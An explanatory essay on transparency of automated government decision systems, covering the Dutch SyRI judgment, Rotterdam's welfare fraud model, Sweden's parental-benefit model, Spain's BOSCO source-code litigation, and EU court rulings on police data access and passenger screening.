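The state's secrecy made it impossible to judge whether the interference was proportionate. The claimants believed that SyRI used deep learning, in which software finds its own patterns in large amounts of data. The state described a simple decision tree that compared existing files. The judges could not tell who was right because the state had withheld the model and offered no other verifiable information. They assumed from ministers' statements to parliament that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but added that the law would have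 allowed it.

The state also said that its inspectorate had validated the model, but the judges could not see how, and they could not assess the danger of discrimination. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that it would make biased connections, for instance with low income or an immigrant background. Human analysts removed false hits, but outsiders did not know how the analysts chose which hits to remove either.

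The judges found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report under these conditions. Even someone the model had not flagged could not find out whether the state had been right to use their data.

The court held that the law was inadequate without insight into the indicators and the model, "or at least" without other safeguards to compensate. It did not conclude that the state must publish its model. An independent review before each project might have been such a safeguard, but SyRI had no such review. Each participating body judged for itself whether its own data were necessary. The steering group's advice was not binding, and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The inspectorate sat in that group, could take part in a project itself, and made the final selection of suspects. If someone independent had examined the indicators,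 the state might have won even while keeping them from the public.

### What the judgment left open

The court struck down SyRI's legal basis, but the claimants did not learn what the system had looked for. They had asked the court to order the state to disclose the models it had used in two projects. The court refused because a separate administrative procedure was available for such requests and because the unlawfulness of the legislation did not oblige the state to disclose the models.

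The judges also did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, but they found that a report significantly affected the person's private life even if no investigation followed. Since the CJEU's 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, claimants could argue that the report was the decision. They would have to show that the authorities drew strongly on it, however, and Dutch rules did not let a report serve as the sole basis for a sanction.

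The judges did not rule on the claims under specific GDPR articles or the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy, or on whether the legislation was clear enough for people to foresee its effects. The section of the act that lets public bodies exchange data to fight fraud remained in force.

The court also did not test the evasion argument. The judgment records the state's fear that citizens would adjust their behaviour, but the judges never asked which indicators a person could change, and they could hardly have done so without a list of them.

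### Rotterdam hands over its model

Rotterdam, which had hosted SyRI projects, also had its own welfare model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture. From 2017 to 2021 it gave each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a fraud risk score between 0 and 1. On average, the city investigated the 1,000 people with the highest scores each year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while others received home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

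In 2021 the city put the model on hold. According to a WIRED story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors had found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results. The city has said that its own tests found bias it could not remove.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) had meanwhile sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries to learn how such systems work. Rotterdam was the only city to hand over its model, and Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published their findings in March 2023. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe how they tested the model in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*.

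Rotterdam's model is a gradient boosting machine, which combines 500 small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. Each tree uses up to nine questions about a person, such as "Is your gender female?", to assign a value, and the software combines the values into the score. The software derived the questions from 12,707 earlier investigations, each labelled as fraud or no fraud. The 315 variables include age, gender, neighbourhood, mental health history, roughly 20 facts about language, and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

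To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the training data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and changed nothing else. They ran both copies through the model and compared how many people scored above the "high risk" threshold, which they set at the top tenth of scores, as the city had done. They repeated this for the other variables and for groups of traits.

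| What the journalists changed for everyone | What happened |
|---|---|
| Gender, from man to woman | 1.25 times as likely to be high risk |
| Age | The average score ranged from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher |
| Dutch language requirement, from passed 720 days ago to not passed | More than 1.5 times as likely to be high risk |
| One child | People with one child were over-represented among high scores by a factor of 1.09 |
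| All measures of Dutch, from strong to poor | About 2.2 times as likely to be high risk |
| Several traits, from single Dutch man to migrant mother | More than five times as likely to be high risk |

In the real data, parents appeared above the threshold almost 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would suggest. The copies showed that having one child accounted for only a small part of this. Most of the difference came from other traits that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship.

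Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the method, which changes one trait and leaves the rest, can create combinations of traits that hardly exist, such as someone over 60 with a small child. They repeated the tests on artificial data and mostly got similar results.

### What the code alone would not have shown

Rotterdam first gave the journalists the source code, a list of variables with their relative importance, and its own evaluations. The source code contained the instructions for building the model from past cases, but not the 500 decision trees that resulted. From the code alone, the journalists could have learned that gender was an input, but not that being a woman raised the score. To learn that, they needed the finished model file, which they got after months of negotiation.

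The code might even have misled readers into thinking that the city tested the model for bias. It included a script for checking whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script.

People under 27 make up about 7 percent of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so the journalists would have expected about 880 of them in the training data, but there were only 52. Age was by far the most important variable in the model, yet the software had learned about young people from just those 52 cases. About half of the people in the training data had broken some rule, compared with about 21 percent of recipients whom the city investigated at random.

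The city had refused to release this data on privacy grounds. It instead sent charts in a web page whose source code accidentally included the records, without names or postcodes. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes the mistake as unusual luck for reporters. The article exaggerates the model's role when it says that the city used the model to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people. The model ranked people for investigation, and investigators and caseworkers handled the cases after that.

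Even with the code, the model and the data, the journalists could not establish whether the higher scores were justified, because the records lacked the fraud labels needed to check whether young people or women had broken the rules more often. Even the labels might not have settled the question. Some of the earlier investigations began with anonymous tips or with campaigns against particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood, and a city finds more violations where it investigates more. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue that older welfare norms about race and gender shaped the city's choice of indicators, an influence the code does not record.

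The city's evaluation found the model 50 percent more accurate than choosing people at random. If that refers to violations found per investigation, 100 investigations would find about 31 violations instead of 21, and the other 69 or so would find none. A city that claims it must keep its method secret because it works should at least be able to publish that figure, which would not help anyone cheat.

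### When knowing the rules helps a cheat

Rotterdam's disclosure did not directly test the evasion argument, because the city had stopped using the model by the time the journalists received it. The city declined to share details of the replacement it was developing. But the list of variables still lets us consider how a dishonest person could have exploited each one.

*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes automated decisions as a series of moves and countermoves. An algorithm estimates a characteristic it cannot measure, such as honesty, from things it can measure. People change those things to get a more favorable estimate, and designers respond, sometimes by revealing less. Bambauer and Zarsky count a change as gaming only if it affects the estimate but not the underlying characteristic. They expect gaming to usually make decisions less accurate.

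Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, accept this definition but think the danger is much rarer than governments and companies claim. For disclosure to help a cheat, the input must be only loosely connected to the conduct the authority is looking for. The cheat must also be able to change the input, gain more from escaping detection than they lose by changing it, and know enough about how the model combines its inputs to change the right ones.

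Water consumption meets all these conditions. Suppose a model flags people who claim to live alone and use less than 10 cubic metres of water a year. A woman collects a single person's benefit but lives with her partner, and her own flat uses 3 cubic metres a year. If she knows the rule, she can run the tap in the empty flat until the model no longer flags her, even though she still lives with her partner. At ten litres a minute, the missing 7,000 litres take less than twelve hours.

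In this case the evasion argument is right, and it applies to the indicator as well as the threshold. A claimant who knew only that water use counts could let the tap run for a whole day to be safe. Instead of relying on secrecy, the ministry could find a better indicator. Monthly readings would be harder to fake, because a flat that uses almost all its water on one day in March still looks empty.

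Age is at the other extreme, because people cannot change it and the city has their dates of birth. Suppose a 28-year-old in Rotterdam works for cash without telling the city, and reads that young people get higher scores. This does not help her hide the job, but it would help an honest 28-year-old complain that the city was investigating her for being young. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a short applicant for a job stocking shelves who learns that the employer prefers tall people. She cannot become taller, but she can point out that the lower shelves need stocking too.

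Most inputs fall somewhere between these two:

| Input | Could a cheat change it cheaply? | What the authority would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Several vehicles registered to one person | Yes, by registering them to a relative | A useful lead |
| A caseworker's comment on appearance | Yes, by dressing differently for the appointment | Very little, since the comment was poor evidence to begin with |
| Passing the Dutch language requirement | No, it can take months of study | Nothing, since the city requires recipients to learn Dutch |
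| An earlier fine or debt on record | No, the record belongs to someone else | Nothing |

Someone who passes the language requirement lowers her score without becoming any more honest about her income, which would be gaming by Bambauer and Zarsky's definition. But a city that wants its welfare recipients to learn Dutch has little reason to object. Cofone and Strandburg make a similar point about people who pay their debts on time only because they have heard it improves their credit score.

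They also argue that complex models are hard to game, since a person may have to change many inputs at once. Rotterdam's model, with 500 trees and 315 variables, seems to support this. But if a model is too complicated for cheats to exploit, honest people can't check it either. The argument is also weaker once an authority publishes the importance of each variable, as Rotterdam did, because cheats can then concentrate on the few that matter most. Rotterdam's most important variable, however, was age, which nobody can change.

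### What secrecy can reasonably cover

The evasion argument applies at most to the indicators that people can easily change, and to their weights and thresholds. SyRI's secrecy covered much more. Publishing the results of the inspectorate's validation or of a bias test would not have helped anyone avoid a flag. Nor would disclosing, after an investigation ended, that a risk report had prompted it.

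Cofone and Strandburg would nearly always publish what a model is built to predict, because the person being scored cannot change that choice. This would have been informative in Rotterdam, where the city told the journalists that the model was meant to detect a wide range of violations, including failures to report changes in living situation or finances. A recipient who forgets a form can therefore count as a positive result, as can someone who hides a second income. People might support using a model to find hidden income but have doubts about using it to find forgotten forms.

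Secrecy can also protect a bad model from criticism. Cofone and Strandburg point out that indicators with little connection to the conduct in question are both the easiest to game and the most embarrassing to publish, so an authority has two reasons to hide them but will tend to mention only the risk of gaming. Rotterdam's comments on appearance fit this description. France's social security agency CNAF told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

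A harder objection applies even to inputs that nobody can change. Cofone and Strandburg quote it from the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, who was writing about tax audits. If the tax office concentrates on people who meet certain criteria and those criteria become public, everyone else knows they can cheat more safely. A Dutch-speaking man of 60 who learns that Rotterdam's model rarely selects people like him might stop declaring his odd jobs. This falls outside the usual definition of gaming because he changes his conduct without changing his score.

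An authority can limit the damage by checking some people at random. If Rotterdam randomly chose 300 of its 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate each year, each would face a 1% chance of being selected, whatever their risk score. The city used random samples alongside the model until 2021. It is uncertain whether such a small chance deters anyone, but the problem comes from concentrating checks on one group as well as from publishing that the authority does so.

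Publishing a retired model is safer than publishing one still in use, but it carries some risk. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and 70 percent of the variables were the same in the 2017–2018 and 2020–2021 versions, so someone who had read the old list would have known most of the new one. Disclosing variables such as age or past fines does no harm, but for something like vehicle registrations, an authority could reasonably wait longer to publish the list or show it only to an independent reviewer.

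### Sweden's inspection of a model that stayed closed

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) would not show reporters how its fraud model worked. The agency used machine learning to select people for checks on temporary parental benefit, which goes to parents who stay home with a sick child. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that an investigation published in November 2024 by Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found that the system singled out some groups disproportionately.

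The Swedish data protection authority, Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten (IMY), then required the agency to answer questions, which journalists could not do. *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, the letter that opened IMY's inspection in June 2025, cites the Lighthouse Reports article as one reason for the inspection. IMY wanted to know how the agency used personal data to choose people for checks, and whether this complied with the GDPR.

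Computer Weekly reports that the agency has since discontinued the model. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* ended the inspection by closing the case (*skriver av ärendet*), without settling whether the processing was lawful. So the inspection helped to stop the model, but parents whom the model had selected still have no official finding on whether it discriminated. The Dutch claimants won a judgment that the law was unlawful, but did not get an inspection of the model.

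The question may come up again in Sweden, where a government inquiry has proposed letting the agency process more personal data to analyse cases and select people for checks. Sweden's human rights institute, the Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter, welcomed better data handling in its response but warned that such analysis risks poor transparency, legal uncertainty and discriminatory results.

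## Public access to the source code of Spain's electricity discount

In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the state to give Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, the source code of BOSCO, the program that determines who gets a discount on their electricity bill. Rotterdam and the Swedish insurance agency, by contrast, largely decided for themselves what to show the journalists who asked about their fraud models.

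BOSCO checks whether applicants meet conditions set out in public regulations rather than looking for fraud, so the government could hardly argue that disclosure would help people evade it. The government's lawyers relied mainly on copyright and the risk of a cyberattack.

### How BOSCO decides

The discount, called the *bono social*, is for households that the law classes as vulnerable. According to the Supreme Court judgment that ended the case (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia 1119/2025*, 2025), a household qualifies if its income is below a limit that depends on household size and is higher in circumstances such as disability or single parenthood. Large families, people on the minimum retirement or permanent disability pension, and recipients of the state's minimum income benefit qualify whatever their income. Poorer households get a larger discount. The rates change, and the official gazette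 published those for 2026 in March (BOE, 2026).

A person applies for the discount through her electricity supplier, which enters her details and those of her household into BOSCO, a program that went into service in November 2017 and is connected to tax and social security databases. Within five working days, the supplier sees that she meets the requirements, that she does not, or that BOSCO could not carry out the check. BOSCO gives a reason only in the third case. This protects her privacy, since the supplier has no need to know her income or that she is a victim of gender violence, but it also means she does not learn why she was found ineligible. She can complain to the consumer authorities.

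In 2021 a court in Madrid treated BOSCO as a mere tool in a procedure that ended with a decision by a public body. The Supreme Court disagreed, because suppliers have to follow BOSCO's result and simply pass it on. Spain's data protection authority had already concluded in November 2024 that BOSCO makes automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### The errors Civio reported

Civio told the courts that BOSCO refused the discount to widows who were entitled to it and asked large families for a consent that the rules did not require. The second complaint is consistent with the ministry's own order, which calls for a check on large families only if they want the higher discount, because they qualify for the ordinary one regardless of income.

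No court has confirmed these errors. The Madrid judge called the claim unfounded because the ministry's documents showed how the program worked, and because BOSCO did not refuse people when it lacked data about them. In such cases, the judge said, applicants only had to send in their papers. But under the ministerial order quoted by the Supreme Court, the supplier rejects the application when BOSCO cannot carry out the check. The Supreme Court recorded the errors as Civio's allegation and did not decide whether they had occurred.

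Civio reported in *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were receiving the discount, although the previous government had expected 2.5 million. It blamed the complicated procedure, the faulty software and the lack of information about refusals. The 4.4 million people without the discount therefore cannot all be attributed to BOSCO's errors, and many of them may never have applied.

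### Seven years of litigation

On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and any other document showing how it worked. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal in Spain. Civio complained to the Council of Transparency and Good Governance, the body that reviews refused requests, and then went to court.

| Date | Body | Source code | Main reasons |
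|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Transparency council | Refused | Copyright |
| December 2021 | Central administrative court, Madrid | Refused | Copyright and the risk of attack. The other documents were enough |
| April 2024 | National Court (Audiencia Nacional) | Refused | Copyright and the risk of attack |
| September 2025 | Supreme Court | Granted in full | The public interest outweighed both |

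The council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code. Civio received and published a functional analysis, which describes what the program is supposed to do, and a set of test cases.

The council's position on access to algorithms has varied. According to Ayuntamiento de Madrid (2025), a report by the city's anti-fraud office, the council upheld two complaints in 2016, in one of its first decisions on the subject. By 2024 the council favoured access again, and it withdrew from the BOSCO case before the Supreme Court hearing, so the state's lawyers defended the council's 2019 decision without it.

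### Asking about the rule

Civio relied on Spain's 2013 transparency law, which lets anyone request information held by public bodies without giving reasons. The GDPR's right of access would not have helped, because BOSCO held no data about the foundation and the foundation had never been refused the discount. Requesters under the Spanish law do not have to show that an automated decision affected them, which claimants against credit agencies in Austria and Germany had difficulty doing. However, the law does not cover private companies such as SCHUFA.

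A requester's reasons can still matter once the state invokes one of the law's limits, because a court then weighs the competing interests. The Supreme Court gave weight to Civio's role as a watchdog. A company that wanted the code only to copy it could make the same request, but would have a weaker case for disclosure.

The two rights also give people different information. A widow who wants to know which income figure BOSCO used for her needs her own data under the GDPR, along with an explanation of how BOSCO reached its result, because the code contains no personal data. She would need the code to find out whether BOSCO treats other widows in the same way, since her explanation would not show this. The Supreme Court noted that the GDPR's duty to explain the logic of a decision does not require disclosing source code, though it does not rule that out.

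### What the code can show

The state argued that nobody needed the code, because the regulations set out the conditions for the discount and anyone who disagrees with a refusal can prove that they qualify. This is true for someone who complains and has the right documents, but they must first suspect a mistake, which is hard when the program gives no reasons. The Supreme Court added that an error in an automatic program is repeated in every similar case. It held that a functional explanation was not enough, because only the code allows an exact comparison with the law.

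An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the income limit for someone living alone is €1,000 a month, and a widow lives on a pension of €700. She qualifies. But the programmer has written the steps like this:

1. If the applicant receives a pension, approve her if it is a minimum retirement or disability pension. Otherwise refuse her.
2. If she receives no pension, approve her if her income is below the limit.

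Both conditions come from the regulations, and the program decides most cases correctly. It refuses the widow because it never checks her income. The functional analysis could list both conditions accurately without revealing this mistake, and the test cases would reveal it only if they included a widow. A programmer reading the code could find it in minutes, and would also see that it affects every low-income pensioner with some other kind of pension.

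Reading the code would not uncover a wrong income figure in the tax records or a supplier's typing error. Readers would also learn much less from the code of a trained model such as Rotterdam's, which did not contain the rules the software had learned, and they would have no regulation to compare such a model with line by line. Anyone requesting a trained model should therefore ask for the model file and test results as well as the code.

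### Copyright in a program written for the state

The ministry argued that BOSCO was its intellectual property and that others could use the code to replicate the program. Spanish copyright law does not protect regulations or official decisions, and Civio first argued that BOSCO was in effect a regulation translated into a programming language. The judges disagreed, regarding BOSCO as a tool for applying the rules and its code as protected like that of any other program. Civio conceded the point at the hearing.

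The state still lost, because the transparency law requires protected interests to be weighed against the interest in access. Any limit on access must be justified and proportionate in the particular case, and the mere possibility that someone could misuse the code was not enough.

The judges also considered the purpose of copyright, which gives authors a temporary monopoly to reward them and let them recover their investment. These aims matter much less when a public body creates a program because it is legally required to, uses it to exercise public powers and does not sell it. The ministry has no competitors in deciding who gets the discount, whereas a rival credit agency could profit from Dun & Bradstreet's scorecard.

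This reasoning does not cover software that the state buys from a company that keeps the rights. The company has an investment to recover, and the transparency law lists economic and commercial interests as a separate ground for refusal. Spanish courts would have to weigh such a case afresh, as American judges have had to do with private software in criminal trials. A ministry can avoid the problem by requiring ownership of the code in the contract.

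The court also stressed that Spain had no independent authority to check that such programs work properly, so citizens depended on access to the code. This reason could weaken over time if Spain introduced such checks. The Dutch judges in the SyRI case had likewise suggested that other safeguards could make up for secrecy. The EU's AI Act is unlikely to provide independent checks for BOSCO, because its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people.

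The judges suggested that the state could reduce the risk of copying by imposing conditions, such as a ban on distributing the code or a duty of confidentiality. The order contains no such conditions. If the ministry insisted on them, Civio could check the program and perhaps report its errors, but the code would not be public, so other programmers could not verify Civio's findings.

### The risk of attack

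The security objection rested on a report by the head of the technical unit that manages BOSCO. An attacker who could study the code might discover a "zero-day" vulnerability, a flaw unknown to the ministry and the software's manufacturers, with no fix available. The attacker could then read or alter BOSCO's database, which includes people's income, disabilities and status as victims of gender violence or terrorism, and perhaps move on to other databases. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) highlights the report's warning that attackers might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Intruders commonly use hijacked servers this way.

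The Supreme Court could not review the lower courts' finding that disclosure carried risks, but it ruled that they had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had advised that disclosing source code makes the vulnerabilities of any application more severe. If that were enough to refuse access, the state could refuse to release any code, and a limit that the law makes conditional would become absolute. The lower courts had also failed to weigh the risk against the public interest. In the Supreme Court's view, the state had not described the dangers precisely enough, and the dangers concerned one small program that the state called auxiliary.

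The judges added that openness can improve security, since outsiders find flaws and officials take more care when they expect others to read the code. They cited Radar COVID, Spain's contact-tracing app, whose code the government had published. The comparison is imperfect, because the app ran mainly on people's phones while BOSCO connects to tax and social security databases. Programmers who never expected anyone to read their code may also have taken shortcuts. These concerns justify reviewing the code before releasing it, but they are weak grounds for withholding it permanently.

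The program's logic is separate from the applicants' records and from the password or digital key that identifies BOSCO to the tax agency, so the ministry can release the code without them. The code may contain an instruction to ask the agency for a person's income, but an attacker who reads it cannot make that request without the password or key. If a programmer has written a password into the code, the ministry can remove it and change it. The transparency law provides for this kind of partial access, as long as the authority tells the requester what it has left out.

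Publishing the code could still expose flaws in the program. If BOSCO failed to check whether the person making an inquiry worked for a supplier, a reader of the code might notice and exploit this. The ministry would need to fix such a flaw whether or not it published the code, and it has had since 2018 to look for one.

Civio had asked, as a fallback, for only the part of the code that makes the decision. The court did not have to rule on this request because it granted access to the whole program. Releasing only that part would have removed most of the security risk and been enough to find the mistake in the invented example. But it might not have revealed an error elsewhere, such as BOSCO misreading the type of pension in the social security records before applying a correct rule.

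### Still waiting for the code

According to its annual report, Civio had not received the code by the end of 2025 and made enforcing the judgment a goal for 2026. In August 2026 the code was not among the case files listed on Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. The ministry could have given it to Civio in confidence, but there is no sign that it did. Until someone outside the government reads the code, the public cannot know whether a programming mistake led to widows being refused the discount, whether the ministry has fixed it or whether the code contains other mistakes.

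Wisner Glusko, in *The Impact of the Bosco Case*, describes the ruling as consolidating algorithmic transparency. It gives Spanish courts a clear precedent, but no known Spanish law or later court decision builds on it. The delay over BOSCO is not unusual. Between 2015 and March 2025, Civio counted 324 cases in which the central government failed to comply with transparency rulings, and 942 involving regional and local governments.

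Vink (2026) reports in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio is preparing new requests that cite the judgment. Its priorities include algorithms in social security and the public employment services. Civio plans to record agencies' arguments for refusing and to choose two or three cases to take to court.

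## Police files and passenger screening checked on a person's behalf

Spain's government had no need for secrecy about BOSCO, because the conditions for the electricity discount were already public. The police often need it, because telling a man that they have opened a file on him can ruin an investigation even if he learns nothing about its contents.

EU law therefore lets the police withhold more than a company may. In return, it gives people indirect access, in which a supervisory authority checks the file for someone who may not see it. But the person usually cannot tell whether the authority checked properly. The CJEU dealt with this problem in a 2023 case about a police record in Belgium and, from a different angle, in a 2022 case about screening air passengers. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, brought both cases.

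### Why the existence of a file can be secret

A credit agency has no reason to hide that it has scored someone, because the customer usually knows that she applied for a loan, and her knowing this does not compromise the formula. But a suspect who learns of a police file may destroy evidence, warn others or leave the country.

If police refuse to answer only the people they are investigating, a refusal reveals the investigation. Suppose a force writes "We hold no data about you" to everyone without a file and "We cannot answer your request" to everyone under investigation. A cocaine importer could send a request every month, carry on while he gets the first answer, and throw away his phone when he gets the second. To avoid revealing who is under investigation, the force has to send the second letter to many people who have no file or a harmless one.

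This harms innocent people. A man the police have confused with a namesake gets the same letter as the importer, and cannot point out a mistake he has not seen. However, police secrecy should end sooner than business secrecy, because a scoring formula can stay valuable for decades, while the reason for hiding a police file normally lapses once the case is closed or the police have arrested the suspect.

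### Notice, access and refusal

The Law Enforcement Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers personal data that police forces, prosecutors and similar bodies use to prevent, investigate and prosecute crime or to carry out sentences. Member states must write its rules into national law, so the details vary. Articles 13 to 17 set out what people can ask for and what a country may let its authorities withhold.

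| Article | What the person can normally get | What national law may allow authorities to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | General information, such as who the controller is, why it processes data and how to complain. In specific cases also the legal basis and the storage period | The extra information for specific cases |
| 14 and 15 | Confirmation that the police hold data about them, and access to the data | All or part of the answer, and the reasons for refusing |
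| 16 | Correction of inaccurate data and deletion of data held unlawfully | The reasons for refusing to correct or delete |
| 17 | A check by the supervisory authority | Everything except the fact that the authority has made its checks and that the person can go to court |

A country may restrict these rights to protect investigations, the prevention and prosecution of crime, public security, national security or the rights of others. As under Article 23 of the GDPR, the restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and it may apply only "to the extent that, and for as long as" it meets that test. If a burglary file names an informant, the police can black out the name and show the victim the rest.

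Unlike the right of access, the duty to correct inaccurate data has no exceptions under Article 16, though the police may conceal why they have refused to correct an entry. If nobody can establish whether a disputed entry is accurate, the police must restrict its use instead of deleting it.

A police force that refuses access must also record its factual or legal reasons and make them available to the supervisory authority. The person may never read this record, but it became important in the Belgian case because a judge can examine it.

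### Ten demonstrations and one e-mail

In 2016 a man whom the CJEU calls BA had a part-time job with a charity. He needed a security clearance to help set up and take down the installations for European Development Days, an event in Brussels. The National Security Authority refused it because he had taken part in ten demonstrations between 2007 and 2016, and he did not appeal.

In February 2020 BA's lawyer wrote to the Organe de contrôle de l'information policière (OCIP), the independent body that supervises Belgian police data, asking it to identify the controllers and order them to give BA access. Belgian law requires requests about police data to go through OCIP, as Gobert stresses in a case note. OCIP replied that BA had only indirect access and that it would check the national police database itself.

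In June it reported by e-mail that it had carried out the necessary verifications. It added that "if necessary, the personal data have been amended or erased" and that the law barred it from providing further information.

BA still did not know whether the police listed the ten demonstrations, whether OCIP had found anything wrong, or who else had received the data. The usual reason for secrecy was weak in his case because the state had told him about the demonstrations four years earlier. Belgian law allowed OCIP to share "certain contextual information", but a royal decree had to define that information, and the government had never issued one.

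BA and the Ligue went to court, but the first judge declined jurisdiction. The Brussels Court of Appeal then observed that the statute allowed people to sue the controller but not OCIP, and that BA could not sue the police either because the law had entrusted the exercise of his rights to OCIP. It added that neither BA nor a judge could tell from the e-mail whether OCIP had done its job.

### What the judge must see and the person may not

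In *Ligue des droits humains ASBL, BA v Organe de contrôle de l'information policière* (case C-333/22, 16 November 2023), the CJEU held that an authority which informs someone of the result of its checks is also deciding to close the matter. That decision affects the person's legal position whether or not the authority found a fault, so the person must be able to challenge it in court.

The Court of Appeal had also asked whether Article 17 was invalid because it lets the authority disclose so little. The Court of Justice upheld the article but read it narrowly, holding that an authority cannot always limit itself to the minimum information. National law has to weigh the reasons for secrecy against the person's interests and should, where possible, leave the authority some discretion. The authority should then consult the police in confidence and decide whether it can disclose, at least briefly,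 what it found and what it had the police change. For BA, one sentence stating whether the police had deleted the entries about the demonstrations might have been enough.

Where secrecy requires the authority to tell the person only the bare minimum, a judge must be able to review whether there were good reasons for this and whether the authority checked the data properly. OCIP's statement that it has made its checks is no longer enough. The judge needs all the grounds and evidence on which the authority relied, along with the reasons the police recorded when they refused access.

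Even after going to court, the person may still not know whether the police have a file on them. The CJEU requires procedures that reconcile secrecy with the right to be heard but does not specify them. Britain, for example, uses special advocates in security cases, who see the secret material and argue for the person but may not discuss it with them. In a 2013 case about a man whom Britain refused to readmit on security grounds, the CJEU required that the person be told at least the essence of the grounds. The 2023 judgment follows that case on what judges must see but does not repeat this minimum for what the person must be told.

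Fuller answers can tip off suspects. If OCIP told everyone without a file that it had found nothing, anyone who received its standard sentence instead, such as the cocaine importer, could infer that the police had a file on them. The CJEU's approach therefore works best for closed investigations and for people like BA, who already know about the entry. In other cases, the authority would have to keep sending the bare answer to many people about whom the police hold nothing.

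Advocate General Medina considered a broad and blanket exemption from direct access in criminal matters incompatible with EU law, according to the press release *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-333/22* (2023). The judges did not rule on this because the Brussels court had asked about remedies. They did describe indirect access as an additional guarantee, relying on the word "also" in Article 17. That description is hard to reconcile with a law that makes indirect access the only route.

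It is also hard to bring a lawsuit when the authority has told you only one sentence. BA had the support of a lawyer and a human rights group. Most people would have to pay to have a judge read a file that may not exist. Few will, so the authority's check will nearly always be the last one.

### How software selects air passengers

Passenger screening affects people who, unlike BA, know of no reason to ask about their data. Under the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive of 2016, airlines send their booking data on everyone who flies between the EU and other countries to a national passenger information unit. The data include the itinerary, payment details, baggage and anyone on the same booking.

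The CJEU reviewed this system on 21 June 2022 in case C-817/19. It upheld the law by reading it narrowly, as it did with the police directive a year later. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the powers must not go beyond what is strictly necessary. For instance, a country that faces no genuine terrorist threat may not screen every flight within the EU.

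Software first compares the bookings with lists of wanted people and objects, or tests them against criteria that the unit has set in advance, and flags possible matches, known as hits. An employee then reviews each hit and passes it to the police only if there is a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. The police may not base a decision that significantly affects someone on the automated result alone.

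An invented set of criteria for drug couriers gives a booking one point each for a ticket bought less than a day before departure, cash payment, a return flight within two days and no checked baggage. Three points produce a hit. The software flags a nurse flying to her father's funeral because she buys the ticket the night before, returns the next day and takes only a cabin bag.

The CJEU requires the criteria to take account of exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones. If the unit deducted a point for travelling with small children, and the nurse's children were on the same booking, she would have only two points and would not come to anyone's attention. The criteria must target people whom the unit can reasonably suspect, and may not rely on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or health. A neutrally worded criterion is also unlawful if it puts a protected group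 at a particular disadvantage. Adding a point for certain meal requests would probably be unlawful for this reason.

In 2018 and 2019, individual review showed that at least five out of six people flagged by the passenger-screening software were false matches. The judges took this figure from a European Commission working document. They did not think it made the system unsuitable, because screening had also identified passengers who did pose a risk, but they concluded that the system depends on the human review working properly. The figure does not measure how many criminals the software missed.

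### Criteria that must not rewrite themselves

The CJEU held that the directive's reference to "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria or their weights, without human intervention or review.

The judges also worried that if nobody can understand why a program produced a hit, the employee reviewing it and anyone monitoring whether the screening is lawful would have little to check. Passengers might lose their right to an effective remedy too, because they could not show that the criteria were discriminatory.

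Suppose the invented system detects that couriers have started paying with prepaid cards, and overnight it moves the point it gave for cash to those cards. It flags a passenger on Friday, and she goes to court a year later. The criteria that officials approved on Monday do not explain why it flagged her. If every version had been saved, an expert could reconstruct what happened, but the software would still have applied a new criterion to her before anyone approved it.

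It is less clear what the judgment means for a trained model that stays fixed while in use, like Rotterdam's welfare model, which the city retrained once a year. The ban covers systems that modify themselves without human review, so a country could argue that its model is allowed because an official approved each version. But the judges' concern about opacity also applies to a fixed model, because keeping 500 decision trees unchanged does little to help an employee who has to explain why they flagged the nurse.

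### Who may examine the criteria

The judgment gives different people different access to the criteria.

| Who | What they may examine |
|---|---|
| The passenger information unit | Everything. It sets the criteria together with the police, reviews them regularly and documents its processing, including the individual reviews |
| The unit's data protection officer | All the data the unit processes, and the criteria and databases it uses |
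| The supervisory authority | The criteria and databases, through investigations, inspections and audits |
| The passenger, before going to court | How the criteria and the program work, but not necessarily the criteria themselves |
| The passenger, in court | All the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, unless state security is at risk |
| The court | All the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, even if state security is at risk |

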